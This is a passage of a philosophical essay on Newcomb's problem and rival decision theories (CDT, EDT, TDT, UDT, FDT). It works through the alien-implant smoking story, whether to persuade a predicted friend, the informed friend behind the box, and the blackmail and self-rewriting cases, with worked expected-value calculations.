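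The longest reply came from a researcher developing infra-Bayesianism, a different formal theory, who thinks that progress there supports the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations, but none of the old attempts to formalise it. The researcher also argues that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so a person who fails to do so is making a mistake, much like someone who keeps abandoning her own plans out of impatience. This applies the argument from commitment to preferences instead of acts, and it will persuade people who already accept that argument about acts.

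They also disagreed about the prior. The researcher considers it subjective, because agents do well in the kinds of world their prior favours and no prior is best in all of them. Dai said he would find an arbitrary prior "pretty unsatisfying". He did not much lower his probability that UDT had been a wrong turn, because he thought the new approach was too far from finished.

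## Deciding whether to persuade someone who has been predicted

A policy can cover what an agent says as well as what she does. Suppose a Predictor has already forecast what an adviser's friend will choose, and the adviser now has a chance to change her mind. The Predictor may or may not have foreseen his advice. In deciding whether to speak, the adviser must also decide whether to treat the forecast about his friend as depending on his own decision.

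### The alien implant

In a story posted on LessWrong, autopsies reveal a small black box in people's brains, apparently put there by aliens. Each box has a dial with two settings. Everyone whose dial was on the first setting smoked and got cancer, and everyone whose dial was on the second did neither. The first setting causes cancer through a simple physical mechanism. Nobody knows whether the box predicts a person's choice by reading the brain or causes that choice by altering the brain. The person deciding whether to smoke enjoys smoking, but would rather give it up than smoke and get cancer.

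The story resembles Newcomb's problem if the device predicts events, and the smoking lesion if it determines them. The author thinks this makes no difference, because non-smokers live and smokers die either way. He considers assigning a probability to each possibility and calculating from those, but dismisses this as an empty ritual.

The calculation mostly supports the author, though. With the payoffs of the smoking lesion, it is the same calculation as for a player who doubts whether the forecast tracks her. Under TDT, the decider should therefore give up smoking if the probability that the device forecasts by modelling her reasoning is above 0.001. Almost anybody in real doubt about the device should follow the author's advice, though somebody who is sure that it writes rather than forecasts should smoke.

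A follower of CDT would ask whether smoking might move the dial. The author accepts that the dials never move in his story, but an investigator who only sees them after death couldn't be certain of that. Schmidtz and Wright discuss a similar doubt about real cigarettes, supposing that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. They would refuse to smoke unless they were sure that the chance of smoking causing cancer was below about one in a thousand. They would also take only the opaque box if they couldn't rule out that their choice influences the prediction, but they would take both once the opaque box became transparent, because seeing the contents would remove the doubt.

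### The argument about teaching people

A commenter objected that the two readings of the story have different implications for someone trying to help others. If there is a forecaster, he wrote, you could save smokers by teaching them TDT. Your convincing them would affect their dials, even though their own choice not to smoke wouldn't. The forecaster foresees that you will convince them and that they therefore won't smoke, so it puts their dials on the safe setting. If there is no forecaster, the people you convince give up smoking and die of cancer anyway.

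The author answered that anyone you manage to convince already has her dial on the safe setting. In his view she "determines" the dial by deciding, just as a player in Newcomb's problem determines what is in the box. You could convince someone whose dial is on the fatal setting only if you were what he calls Super-Omega. The Predictor (Omega, in the thread) can't predict this being, which arrives after the Predictor has left and reverses what the player was about to do. A player whose choice is reversed can take both boxes and still get the million, or take one and get nothing.

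If the match between dials and choices is perfect, the author is right that everyone who can be convinced is already safe. But this doesn't settle whether an adviser should try to convince anyone. Suppose he convinces a friend, and her dial is on the safe setting. If the device forecasts her choice, the dial may be on that setting because he was going to convince her, in which case it would have been on the fatal setting if his reasoning had led him to keep quiet. If the device writes her choice, her dial was safe regardless of what he decided, and at most his speech was the means by which the device kept her from smoking. An onlooker would see the same conversation and the same healthy friend in both cases.

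### When the adviser speaks

The two of them were partly talking about different situations. It helps to imagine the adviser in front of Newcomb's boxes with a friend who will take both if the adviser says nothing. Assume also that the forecast of the friend's choice is right unless it fails to anticipate the adviser's persuasion.

If someone persuades the player to one-box before the Predictor studies her, his persuasion is an ordinary cause of the box being filled, because the Predictor examines a player who has already decided to one-box. A follower of CDT should therefore try to persuade her too. He even has a reason to teach her TDT, which he believes is false, because a player who accepts it will one-box when the time comes. A half-hearted promise to one-box wouldn't be enough. Schwarz, who doesn't think anybody can rationally decide to one-box, says that people who had bound themselves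 would carry out the plan blindly. He adds that Spohn endorsed binding ourselves in this way even if we don't know whether we will ever face the problem.

If a causal adviser stays with his friend after the Predictor has filled the box, CDT tells him to talk her back into taking both boxes. A Predictor that foresees this won't fill the box, so he would also have to commit in advance to staying silent.

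But if the adviser speaks after the forecast, a Predictor that understands his friend perfectly can still get her wrong, because what she has heard is part of her algorithm's input. She might one-box after hearing his argument and two-box without it. The Predictor therefore has to know which of these computations she will run, and so whether the adviser will speak. If it knows this, it has foreseen the persuasion, and otherwise he is in Super-Omega's position.

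There may also be no Predictor, only a box that somebody filled or left empty for unrelated reasons. In that case, persuading the friend just costs her the $1,000.

| | Her payoff if he is silent | Her payoff if he persuades her | Change, by TDT | Change, by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | +$999,000 | +$999,000 |
| After it, foreseen | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | +$999,000 | −$1,000 |
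| After it, unforeseen | $1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| No Predictor | $1,000 or $1,001,000 | $0 or $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

### What persuasion is worth

An adviser who arrives after the forecast usually won't know whether the Predictor foresaw him. Let *f* be the probability that it did. By TDT's standards, persuading his friend gains her

$$999{,}000f - 1{,}000(1-f) = 1{,}000{,}000f - 1{,}000$$

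dollars, so he should do it if *f* is above 0.001. This is the same formula as for a player who doubts whether the forecast tracks her, with *f* in place of *q*.

The formula assumes that he succeeds. If he succeeds with probability *r*, the effort costs him *c* dollars, and he values her money as much as his own, the attempt is worth *r*(1,000,000*f* − 1,000) − *c*. With a 20% chance of convincing her and a 5% chance that the Predictor foresaw it, the attempt is worth $9,800 minus *c*.

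He should include in *f* only the chance that the forecast would have been different if his reasoning had led him to stay silent. If the Predictor filled the box only because of his years of campaigning for one-boxing, his reputation has the same role as a player's old forum posts, and speaking now costs his friend $1,000.

Someone who thinks free choices can't be foreseen will put *f* at zero. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, a web page written by a two-boxer, Schlesinger recommended both boxes in 1974 on the grounds that voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable. With *f* at zero, speaking loses $1,000 on every theory. But the Predictor's record is evidence against that estimate, particularly if some earlier players changed their minds after talking to friends. An adviser who wants a better estimate of *f* should look at those games rather than the overall success rate.

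The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a friend who would otherwise take one box. Talking her into taking both gains her $1,000 if the Predictor didn't foresee the conversation and loses her $999,000 if it did, for an expected gain of 1,000 − 1,000,000*f* dollars. A follower of TDT who is nearly certain that he is unpredictable should therefore tell one-boxers to take both.

Once the box has been prepared, *f* no longer matters to a follower of CDT. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, confirm that two-boxing has a causal expected value exactly $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever the player believes about the contents. An adviser can compare speaking with staying silent in the same way. He may fully expect the people he persuades to take one box to leave with a million dollars, and still count each success as a loss of $1,000.

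### Whether the persuader has something the chooser lacks

The commenter claimed that the persuader's act affects the dial, although the smoker's own choice doesn't. It is easy to see the appeal. We are used to the idea that a teacher can save lives, while it sounds odd for a smoker to save herself by a choice she makes after the dial has its setting. But the teaching also comes after the dial has its setting. With a forecaster, the diagram looks like this:

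```
adviser's reasoning → persuasion → friend's choice
adviser's reasoning → forecast → dial → cancer
friend's reasoning → friend's choice
friend's reasoning → forecast
```

No arrow leads to the dial from either the persuasion or the friend's choice, so neither affects it if "affect" means "cause". If "affect" covers logical dependence, both people's decisions affect the dial. The adviser's decision matters to the forecast only because the friend would respond to what he says. If her reasoning had returned "smoke" even after she heard his argument, the dial would have been on the fatal setting however well he argued. The forecast therefore depends on her decision in the same way as it depends on his.

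Elsewhere in the thread, the commenter offered a different explanation. He wrote that a player's choice doesn't influence what is in the box, but that the kind of person she is causes both her choice and the contents, and she can change what kind of person she is at any time before she faces the boxes. The author replied that someone who isn't the kind of person to accept this reasoning can't make herself accept it, any more than she can reset her dial. This seems too strong, since people do come to accept arguments they once rejected. But a change after the forecast doesn't help the commenter, because the kind of person the player has become didn't cause the forecast. The Predictor either foresaw the change or missed it.

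A two-boxer can therefore tell the adviser what she would tell the player, that the dial is already set and talking won't move it. A one-boxer will also answer as before. The teaching example is Newcomb's problem with an adviser added, so it gives no independent proof that anybody influences a past forecast. But it does imply that anyone who already accepts TDT should also consider forecasts about other people whenever those forecasts depend on her own decisions.

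### Ten dials in a hundred

The commenter also argued by counting. Suppose 10 out of 100 living people have the dial on the fatal setting, and a campaign convinces all 100 to avoid smoking. If the device doesn't forecast anything, those 10 will still get cancer, so the campaign saves nobody. For it to save them while the number of deaths stayed at 10, someone else would have to get cancer in place of each person saved, which doesn't happen. If the device had predicted the campaign, all 100 dials would have been on the safe setting and nobody would have died.

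He concluded that a perfect match without a forecaster is close to impossible. Either nobody can convince the 10, or the match breaks down as soon as somebody does. The author accepted that nobody can convince them. He compared them to the many stubborn two-boxers he had met, and asked at what correlation (51%, 98%, 99.999999%) the story was supposed to become impossible. He seems right on this point, since a device that makes people stubborn involves no contradiction. But this doesn't help an adviser, who still can't convince the 10 people he most wants to reach.

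The author also argued that the share of people with the fatal setting could fall. The dials of living people never move, but new people are born, and perhaps only 5 of the next 100 will have the fatal setting. He wrote that if we eventually convinced everybody, that would mean everybody by then had the safe setting.

Whether a falling share is a reason to campaign depends on why it fell. If the aliens watch how people argue about smoking and set the dials of newborn children accordingly, the campaign lowers the share by ordinary causation. If they set the dials by forecasting the campaign, then under TDT the lower share counts in favour of campaigning. But if they choose the settings for unrelated reasons, a lower share makes people easier to convince, and a successful campaign is only a sign that the share has gone down. The gum case was like this last case, since half the population still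 carried the gene after everybody gave up gum.

According to the author, the number of people who will die of cancer in real life is just as fixed, because everyone who is going to die of it will. That is true of any future event, including ones we can easily prevent, so it can't show whether a campaign is worthwhile. The adviser needs to compare how many people would die with and without his campaign. The commenter at least makes that comparison in the counting argument, but it relies on causal assumptions about the device that a follower of EDT wouldn't use to choose.

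### Counting everybody else's choice

An evidential decider can claim to influence many more people without talking to anyone. *Evidential Decision Theory and Mass Mind Control*, a forum post, looks at Newcomb's problem from the position of an ordinary person who has to guess what the players will do. When he sees the first player take one box, he becomes slightly more confident that later players will do the same, even though she is unusually philosophical and so isn't typical. If he is working through old records, he also becomes slightly more confident that players who chose before her took one box.

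If the player follows EDT, she can count all these other choices as long as she doesn't know what they were. According to the post, 50 to 100 billion people have ever lived. If her decision correlates with a change in only one in a thousand of their decisions, that is at least 50 million people.

These figures are only expectations, and the post describes the size of the effect as uncertain. The effect depends on how much the player already knows about other people. Suppose she began with no idea how common one-boxing is, treats people as interchangeable, and has seen *n* of them choose. By the usual rule for updating such an estimate, her one-boxing rather than two-boxing raises the probability that a given stranger one-boxes by 1/(*n* + 3). This difference is one in a thousand after she has watched about a thousand people. After she has watched a million, the 50 million falls to about 50,000.

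Commenters on the post objected that changing an estimate of other people's decisions isn't the same as changing their decisions. One thought the argument was mainly a reason not to use EDT. The author stood by his argument, explaining that he considers the future as fixed as the past and treats correlation and causation alike when choosing.

Under TDT, the player should count only the members of this audience whose choices follow from the same computation she is running, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma against someone similar. They may be a tiny part of the 50 million, especially since most people in history never considered a question like hers. Similarly, an adviser deciding whether to speak can count other advisers who are weighing the same question on the same grounds, but not everybody who gives similar advice.

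### A friend who has looked in the box

So far, the adviser has known no more about the contents of the boxes than his friend does. One of the best arguments for causal decision theory supposes that he can see inside. Yudkowsky's friend behind the box, who can see inside but can't signal, would want the player to take both boxes whatever she saw. Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* uses this to argue for taking both boxes, on the principle that people should do what a better-informed friend would advise. The original problem includes no such friend, but the player already knows what she would say.

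He derives this from the principle that if you prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. To support the principle, he imagines someone who registers her choice, learns the answer, and can then change her choice for a small fee. If she follows EDT, she would register one-boxing and plan to stick to it, but after seeing the contents she would pay to switch, whether the box was full or empty.

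A follower of UDT avoids this inconsistency, but only by making a choice that most people reject. She would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing a full box, so she doesn't prefer both boxes given every answer, and the principle doesn't tell her to two-box.

Defenders of EDT have to reject the principle, at least if preferring A means that A would be better news, because the gum statistics are then a counterexample. Chewing is better news for someone who knows whether they carry the gene, whichever is true, but worse news for someone who doesn't know. Schwarz agrees that the principle fails for news, but he thinks this shows only that better news and a better choice are different things.

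Ahmed gives a counterexample in which a soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before a battle. Armour would greatly improve his chance of surviving, which he values far more than drink, so he should buy it. But if a time-traveller tells him he will die, armour is a waste of money, and if the time-traveller tells him he will live, he doesn't need it. Ahmed concludes that the soldier should buy drink whichever he hears, but armour if he hears nothing.

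Schwarz disagrees about what the soldier should do after hearing the news. If the soldier learns that he will die and decides against armour, he should think it quite likely that he will die of a blow armour would have stopped, so his decision looks like a mistake. If he decides to buy it, he expects to die in armour, and the money looks wasted. Neither decision is stable under CDT. If he learns that he will live, he should still buy armour if he cares about injuries, and if he doesn't, either choice can be rational. So he doesn't prefer the same option whichever news he hears, and the case is not a counterexample to the principle. Schwarz suspects that people's reactions to the soldier follow their reactions to Newcomb's problem, in which case the example won't change anyone's mind.

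A two-boxer could also give up the general principle and keep a narrower one that applies only to questions whose answers the choice can't causally affect. This would exclude the soldier's case, because his survival depends causally on his armour, but still cover the box, whose contents don't depend causally on the player's choice. The narrower principle is enough to support two-boxing, but it is very close to the causal dominance principle, which one-boxers already reject.

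A case from Spencer and Wells shows why even two-boxers need to be careful when they appeal to what a better-informed friend would recommend. A player can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes. If it expected her to take one of them, it put all the money in the other, and if it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each. One of the boxes always holds at least $50, so a friend who had looked inside would never recommend the envelope. Spencer and Wells still think a rational player takes it, because a player who picks a box will probably find it empty. The friend would recommend different boxes depending on what she saw, and the player can't follow that advice without hearing it. In Newcomb's problem, the friend would recommend the same option whatever she saw. Spencer and Wells therefore reject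 causal dominance as a general rule but still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the player knows which option would actually get her more.

### When the informed friend can speak

In Elga's short philosophical play *Newcomb University* (2020), the informed friend gets a chance to plead. Professor Evidentia follows EDT and wants her visitor, Ms. Neutra, to suffer as few electric shocks as possible. A week earlier, a device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra during the visit. It gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia wouldn't shock her, and none if it predicted that she would. Evidentia doesn't know which happened. She expects a total of one shock if she fires her stun gun and twenty if she doesn't, so she prepares to fire.

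Neutra knows whether she received the twenty shocks. She says that she shares Evidentia's goal, has more evidence, and wants Evidentia to stop. Evidentia accepts all of this but isn't persuaded. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened, Evidentia covers her ears, because either answer would make her put down the gun. The device would have predicted that, so Neutra would already have received the twenty shocks.

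In a footnote, Elga works out whether Neutra, who in fact remembers no shocks, gains anything by pleading if she follows EDT herself. The prediction was evidently "shock", so she is already confident that Evidentia will fire. But suppose Evidentia is certain to fire if Neutra says nothing, and there is a 1% chance that Evidentia won't fire if Neutra pleads. Then pleading lowers the expected number of shocks from 1 to 0.99. Under these assumptions Neutra should plead, though the advantage is small.

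UDT can recommend the opposite to Neutra. Suppose pleading would succeed, and the device predicted it with probability *f*. A policy of silence leads to one shock. A policy of pleading leads to none if the device didn't predict the plea and twenty if it did. Pleading therefore saves 1 − 20*f* shocks on average, so Neutra should plead only if *f* is below 5%, even though she remembers a painless week.

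The characters later swap roles, because the device turns out to have scanned Neutra by mistake. Evidentia now agrees that kindness requires Neutra to shock her, but admits she hopes Neutra won't. So someone can hope that another person won't do what she thinks that person ought to do. A one-boxer can use this against the argument from the friend behind the box. When that friend sees the million, she may well hope the player takes both boxes, since the player would then leave with $1,000 more. But that doesn't mean she thinks the player, who hasn't seen the money, would be right to take both.

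If the friend behind the box could call out advice that the player would follow, the Predictor would have to predict her advice too. Under CDT or EDT, she calls "take both" whatever she sees. A Predictor that expects this leaves the box empty, so she usually sees an empty box, and her advice gets the player $1,000. Under UDT, she stays silent when the box is full unless the chance that the Predictor foresaw her advice is below one in a thousand, and players with such friends usually get the million. The causal decision theorist will object that this friend can see $1,001,000, could get all of it for the player by speaking, and stays silent because of a prediction that nobody can now change.

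## Weighing the objection that the boxes are already filled

People who take both boxes mostly do so because the Predictor has left and nothing the player does now will move money into or out of the opaque box. The philosophers Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce all defended versions of CDT that are consistent with this reasoning. They disagree about how to work out what would follow from an act, but all rank acts by the expected value of what each would bring about, as Gallow explains in *Decision and foreknowledge*.

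### Control over a belief and control over a fact

Gallow makes the causal case with a problem simpler than Newcomb's. A player can take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty. If a perfectly accurate predictor expected her to take Lefty, both boxes hold $100, and if it expected her to take Righty, both hold $10. A follower of EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so she would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A follower of CDT is indifferent because the two boxes hold the same amount.

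Most people feel some pull towards Lefty. Gallow thinks this is because they mistake control over how much money they have reason to expect for control over how much money there is. The player does control how much she has reason to expect, since she gains evidence that there is $100 in each box as she leans towards Lefty and loses it as she leans towards Righty. He thinks the illusion goes away if you imagine watching a friend who is about to pay $90 for Lefty when you can see $100 in both boxes, because she is throwing the $90 away. Lewis accused followers of EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that they choose an act because it is good news about something the act can't affect.

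The example isolates the causal intuition well, but a small change revives the old disagreement. Suppose Righty has a cent taped to the lid. CDT now recommends Righty. Everyone who takes the advice leaves with $10.01, while everyone who ignores it leaves with $100. A causal decision theorist will say that each person with $10.01 was facing two boxes with $10 in each, and made a cent more than she could have made by taking the other box.

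Lewis's complaint fits EDT better than it fits TDT. In another of Gallow's cases, Santa has left two presents, a toy for one child and a lump of coal for the other. One child has a purely decorative sticker to put on either present. An oracle who can see the future tells her that the present she puts the sticker on contains the toy. Under EDT she should put it on her own present, since that would mean the toy is hers. Gallow thinks she has no reason to prefer either present, and on the careful reading of TDT, a follower of TDT seems to agree. Santa didn't consult the child's reasoning, and if it had led her to put the sticker on the present with the coal, the oracle would have reported coal. A follower of TDT therefore doesn't always choose the act that would be good news, but must still explain why the Predictor's forecast is anything more than news.

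Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, puts the causal point in everyday terms. Suppose an ordinary box is empty. By the normal rules of English, if the player took it and left the other one, she would get an empty box. He allows that if the Predictor is very reliable, people can also hear the question of what she would get in a "backtracking" way, on which she would get a million because the Predictor would have foreseen her choice. But he finds the ordinary reading much more natural when the Predictor is less reliable. Since English permits both readings, usage alone doesn't settle which one the player should use to make her choice.

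### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers have a famous retort, which is to point at their bank balances. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play against a 99% Predictor:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 get $1,000,000 | 10 get nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 get $1,001,000 | 990 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Causal decision theorists reply by comparing people who faced the same boxes. Whether the opaque box was full or empty, the two-boxers got more. One-boxers are rich because nearly all of them had a full box, and each would have been $1,000 richer for taking both. The Predictor gives good opportunities to people with a certain disposition. In Yudkowsky's version of this reply, a superintelligence might just as well reward everyone who believes that the sky is green. Acquiring that belief could be worth it for a million dollars,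 but the belief would still be false.

The gum statistics show the same pattern, since chewers did better within each group but worse overall. Anybody could ask a chewer why she is dying if she is so smart, but only a follower of EDT would think this a good reason to stop chewing. So a higher average can't by itself show that one-boxing is rational. To use the retort, one-boxers who follow TDT need a further claim, which is itself part of the dispute, that a player who reasoned differently would have faced a different box, whereas no reasoning would have given a chewer different genes. It makes sense to compare the averages if that claim is right, but otherwise the causal theorist's comparison is the right one.

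Gibbard and Harper had another reply, which Yudkowsky quotes at length. In their 1978 variant, each subject opens the opaque box and sees its contents before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Out of a million subjects, 10,000 find a million dollars, and only 100 of those also take the thousand. The others explain that people who would take it don't become millionaires. Gibbard and Harper consider this absurd, since the million is already in the subject's hands and both CDT and EDT imply that she should take the $1,000 too. The argument from wealth implies that she should leave it, so they conclude that the argument must be flawed.

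This works well against EDT, whose followers take the thousand and so usually find nothing in the first box. They can't appeal to wealth in one problem and ignore it in the other. Followers of UDT, and of TDT on a careful reading, accept the conclusion and leave the money behind.

Yudkowsky accepts it too, and objects to how Gibbard and Harper judge absurdity. They ask whether the choice looks sensible to someone who already reasons as they do, and by that test nobody could ever have grounds for changing theories. He imagines Abby, whose brain has a fault. Whenever she has exactly four options, she takes the one that comes first alphabetically, and this feels right to her. Offered a 50% chance of $1,000, a 90% chance of $10,000 and an 8% chance of $100, she sensibly picks the second. If she is also offered a 10% chance of $10, she picks the 8% chance of $100, because "eight" comes first alphabetically.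 The extra option costs her nearly $9,000 on average. Abby can discover her fault by looking at the results of her choices instead of relying on how the choices feel.

The story shows that a strong sense of absurdity can be mistaken, but not that Gibbard and Harper's is. Abby's choice causes her to lose money, so under CDT she should also repair herself. To a causal decision theorist, the 9,900 millionaires who left the thousand each gave up $1,000 and got nothing for it.

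### Two ways of keeping score

Schwarz questions whether followers of FDT do better, since the answer depends on which cases we count. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin someone, and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing like this will ever happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom target people who would refuse. Among people who have received a demand, however, a follower of CDT loses a dollar, while a follower of FDT is ruined. Similarly, whatever the player sees in the transparent boxes, she leaves with $1,000 more if she follows CDT.

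Followers of FDT may still do better over a lifetime, because fewer people will try to blackmail them. Schwarz agrees that lifetime success is a reasonable measure for an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build. The engineer's answer would depend on the environment, since someone could also set out to give followers of FDT worse options. But Schwarz sees no reason why that answer should determine what someone does after receiving a blackmail letter, because refusing won't change the fact that the letter came.

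An engineer could also get many of FDT's benefits by giving the agent different aims instead. In Schwarz's version of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish Twinky confesses. But suppose she minds her clone's years as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the pair serves two years in total if Twinky also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse, so CDT permits it. Similarly, a man too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay without any new theory of choice. These agents would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never come up.

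This is a good answer to the worry that evolution ought to have weeded out followers of CDT. It doesn't help a player who wants only money and has the boxes in front of her. Yudkowsky tells her to care more about winning than about having a respectable theory. But a two-boxer also wants as much money as possible and thinks taking both boxes is how to get it.

### Approving of the disposition and rejecting the act

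In Yudkowsky's most dramatic version of the problem, a black hole is heading for Earth. The clear box holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and the opaque box is either empty or holds a device with a 99% chance. The person choosing follows CDT and says he will take both. A bystander pleads that it would be better if he had a procedure that took only the opaque box. He agrees that it would have been better to adopt one earlier, but says it's too late now. She cries that it is too late only because he believes it is. He concedes that the box would have been full all along if he had falsely believed he could affect it, but says it's empty because he doesn't believe anything false.

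His position is consistent, since we can wish that somebody had held a false belief and still think she would have been wrong to hold it. But he concedes a lot by accepting that the contents of the box correlate with his own reasoning at this moment. He denies only that this is a reason to reach a different conclusion. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who feels tempted to switch when the Earth is at stake never really followed CDT. The temptation may not prove much, because the stakes are higher on both sides, and if the box is empty, leaving the 5% device behind destroys the only chance anyone had.

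CDT approves of both becoming a one-boxer and resolving early to one-box because either causes the Predictor to expect one-boxing. Taking one box later can't cause that. A follower of CDT who could rewrite how she decides would therefore do so, and Yudkowsky argues that on a large class of problems she would make herself imitate a follower of TDT.

The imitation has a gap in it, though. Suppose she rewrites herself on Tuesday. One Predictor studied her on Monday and has already filled or emptied its box, and another will study her on Wednesday. The rewriting can affect Wednesday's forecast but not Monday's. By CDT's standards, the best design is one that takes one box from the Wednesday Predictor and both boxes from the Monday one. If both forecasts are perfect, the results are:

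| | Monday's Predictor | Wednesday's Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT, unable to change | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Follows CDT, rewrites herself on Tuesday | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Follows TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Even if Monday's Predictor foresaw the rewriting in full detail, it makes no difference to her, because she can't now cause the Predictor to have foreseen something else. The same goes for a twin who already reasoned as she did on Monday. When she considers redesigning herself to cooperate with that twin, she treats the twin's redesign as something she doesn't cause, so she keeps the option of defecting.

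To a follower of TDT, the Tuesday deadline looks arbitrary, since both Predictors know the same things about her and reward the same choice. A causal decision theorist disagrees, because a choice can't affect what happened before it, just as a vaccination on Tuesday can't prevent earlier infections.

### A push from outside

If CDT is right about what the act contributes, an experiment should be able to show it. Yudkowsky describes the test that a causal decision theorist might propose, in which some force that the Predictor couldn't foresee presses the button the player wasn't going to press.

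| | Forecast | She presses the button | The force presses the other one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT | Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 |
| Follower of TDT | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Both players get exactly $1,000 more with two boxes than with one. Medical researchers rely on tests of this kind, assigning treatments by coin toss so that nothing about the patients influences who gets what. A trial that assigned chewing gum at random would show that gum protects people, and the right advice would be to chew it. It seems fair to ask why we should rely on random assignment when deciding whether to chew gum but not when deciding how many boxes to take.

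A follower of TDT can accept every number in the table. Her own diagram implies them, because the push sets the act directly and cuts it off from her computation, while the forecast still depends on the computation. She can reply that the act is no longer her decision when the force presses the button. The test measures what it's worth to end up with both boxes, given a forecast of whatever she was going to do, but she wants to know what would happen if her own reasoning ended in "both". The two questions have the same answer with gum, because no gene depends on anyone's conclusion, but different answers with the boxes, because the forecast depends on hers.

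This reply doesn't show that TDT is right, because TDT and causal decision theory predict the same results, so the test can't refute either. A causal decision theorist may still say that her theory isolates the one thing a chooser is responsible for, which is the difference the chooser's act makes, apart from anything merely correlated with it.

Yudkowsky proposes a rival experiment in which a follower of CDT tries one-boxing just once, out of curiosity. A whim like this would break most correlations, but the Predictor foresees it, so she finds a million dollars. He suggests a similar experiment for a follower of EDT who lacks the gene and avoids gum. If abscesses were temporary and not fatal, she could chew gum for a few months and see that she got fewer of them, contrary to the high rate she had associated with chewing. He says that only a follower of TDT will find that trying the other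 option brings the result she had calculated for it.

The causal decision theorist can answer that on the curious round, the Predictor expects her to one-box, so she now thinks the box is full and that taking both would have won her $1,001,000. Yudkowsky compares her to a physicist who changes predictions after hearing that someone plans an unusual experiment. The comparison is a little harsh, because she would always have revised the probability of a full box as she learned more. Yudkowsky also concedes that no observation could refute CDT, EDT or TDT, since they disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

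### One computation with two answers

Yudkowsky also objects to what CDT asks an agent to imagine. Suppose Andy's 7 a.m. copy has already settled what is in the box. If Andy follows CDT, he thinks the box would still be empty even if he took only that one. But then the copy would have chosen both boxes while Andy chose one, although they run the same computation, and Andy knows enough to see that this is impossible. The same problem arises in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who is 99% sure that her twin will defect values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, even though she knows that if she cooperates, her perfect twin will too, and she will get the full million.

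A careful follower of CDT can avoid the contradiction by supposing something only about her act, and nothing about the output of her computation. Andy's reasoning might return "both" while a hardware fault makes his hand take one box, which is improbable but possible. Gallow describes the relevant kind of supposition in much this way. To find out what would have happened, we consider a scenario in which the choice doesn't depend on its own past, and then trace the changes forward. Historians do the same when they ask what would have followed if Oswald hadn't fired, and nobody accuses them of incoherence. The $10,000 measures what cooperating would achieve, given how likely the twin is to cooperate anyway, and was never meant to predict what a cooperator would receive.

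So the charge of inconsistency fails against the better versions of CDT. But if Andy evaluates one-boxing by imagining that his hand moves independently of his reasoning, he is again imagining a push from outside, this time from a malfunction instead of a stranger's finger. A follower of TDT will object that she isn't deciding whether to malfunction.

TDT also requires its followers to suppose impossible things. A TDT agent in fact returns "one box", so when she imagines returning "both", she too is imagining something that couldn't have happened. Yudkowsky admits this but claims a narrower advantage, that she doesn't yet know which output is impossible, whereas Andy already knows that one computation can't have two outputs.

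### Making an exception of oneself

Bob, the follower of CDT who stops inferring what is in the box once he is the player, also illustrates Yudkowsky's broader complaint that CDT treats the chooser as if she stood outside the world and reached into it. He remarks that dropping an anvil on your head is enough to show that no boundary separates you from the world. A causal diagram of the whole universe would include every experimenter, leaving nobody outside it to intervene.

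This is less damaging than it sounds. A follower of CDT can use the same diagram for herself as for everyone else, and can believe that she is a typical two-boxer with a typical empty box. She needs a special operation only to compare her options. TDT also singles out the decider in this way, since its follower sets the output of her own computation by hand and erases any arrows into it. TDT does have one advantage, which is that its figure for each option in Newcomb's problem matches what an onlooker would conclude on learning that the player had chosen it, and CDT's figures don't.

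Both sides recommend looking at the choice from outside, but they imagine different onlookers. Someone who knows only what the player knows will hope she takes one box, because that would mean she is about to be rich. Someone who can see the money, like Gallow's observer or the friend behind the box, will hope she takes both.

### The $100 side bet

The third button lets the agent take both boxes and bet $100 to get back $500 if the opaque box is full. The argument about this button is different because CDT's own followers would be embarrassed to lose this way.

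The bet is worth 500*p* − 100 dollars, where *p* is the probability that the box is full, so she should want it only if *p* is above 0.2. The 63% estimate that made the bet look attractive came from players in general. She has better evidence than that, because she knows something about herself. If *c* is her probability that she will take one box, then with a 99% Predictor

$$p = 0.99c + 0.01(1-c) = 0.01 + 0.98c$$

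and *p* is above 0.2 only if *c* is above about 0.19. To put *p* at 0.63, she would have to think she was about 63% likely to one-box, which is a strange thing for a convinced two-boxer to believe.

Many causal decision theorists say that an agent should keep revising her beliefs as she deliberates, and here this leads her to a safe answer. Suppose she starts by expecting to one-box, so *p* is 0.99 and the third button looks best. As she leans towards pressing it, she realises that the Predictor will have foreseen a two-boxer. This lowers *p* to about 0.01 and makes the bet worth −$95, so she switches to taking both boxes without the bet. Expecting to do that leaves *p* at 0.01, so she has no reason to switch again.

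This also answers Yudkowsky's objection that she would have to know her decision before making it, because she only needs a rough idea that she is the two-boxing type. His argument succeeds against someone who insists that her choice is independent of the forecast and so learns nothing from leaning one way or the other, but CDT doesn't require anyone to think that.

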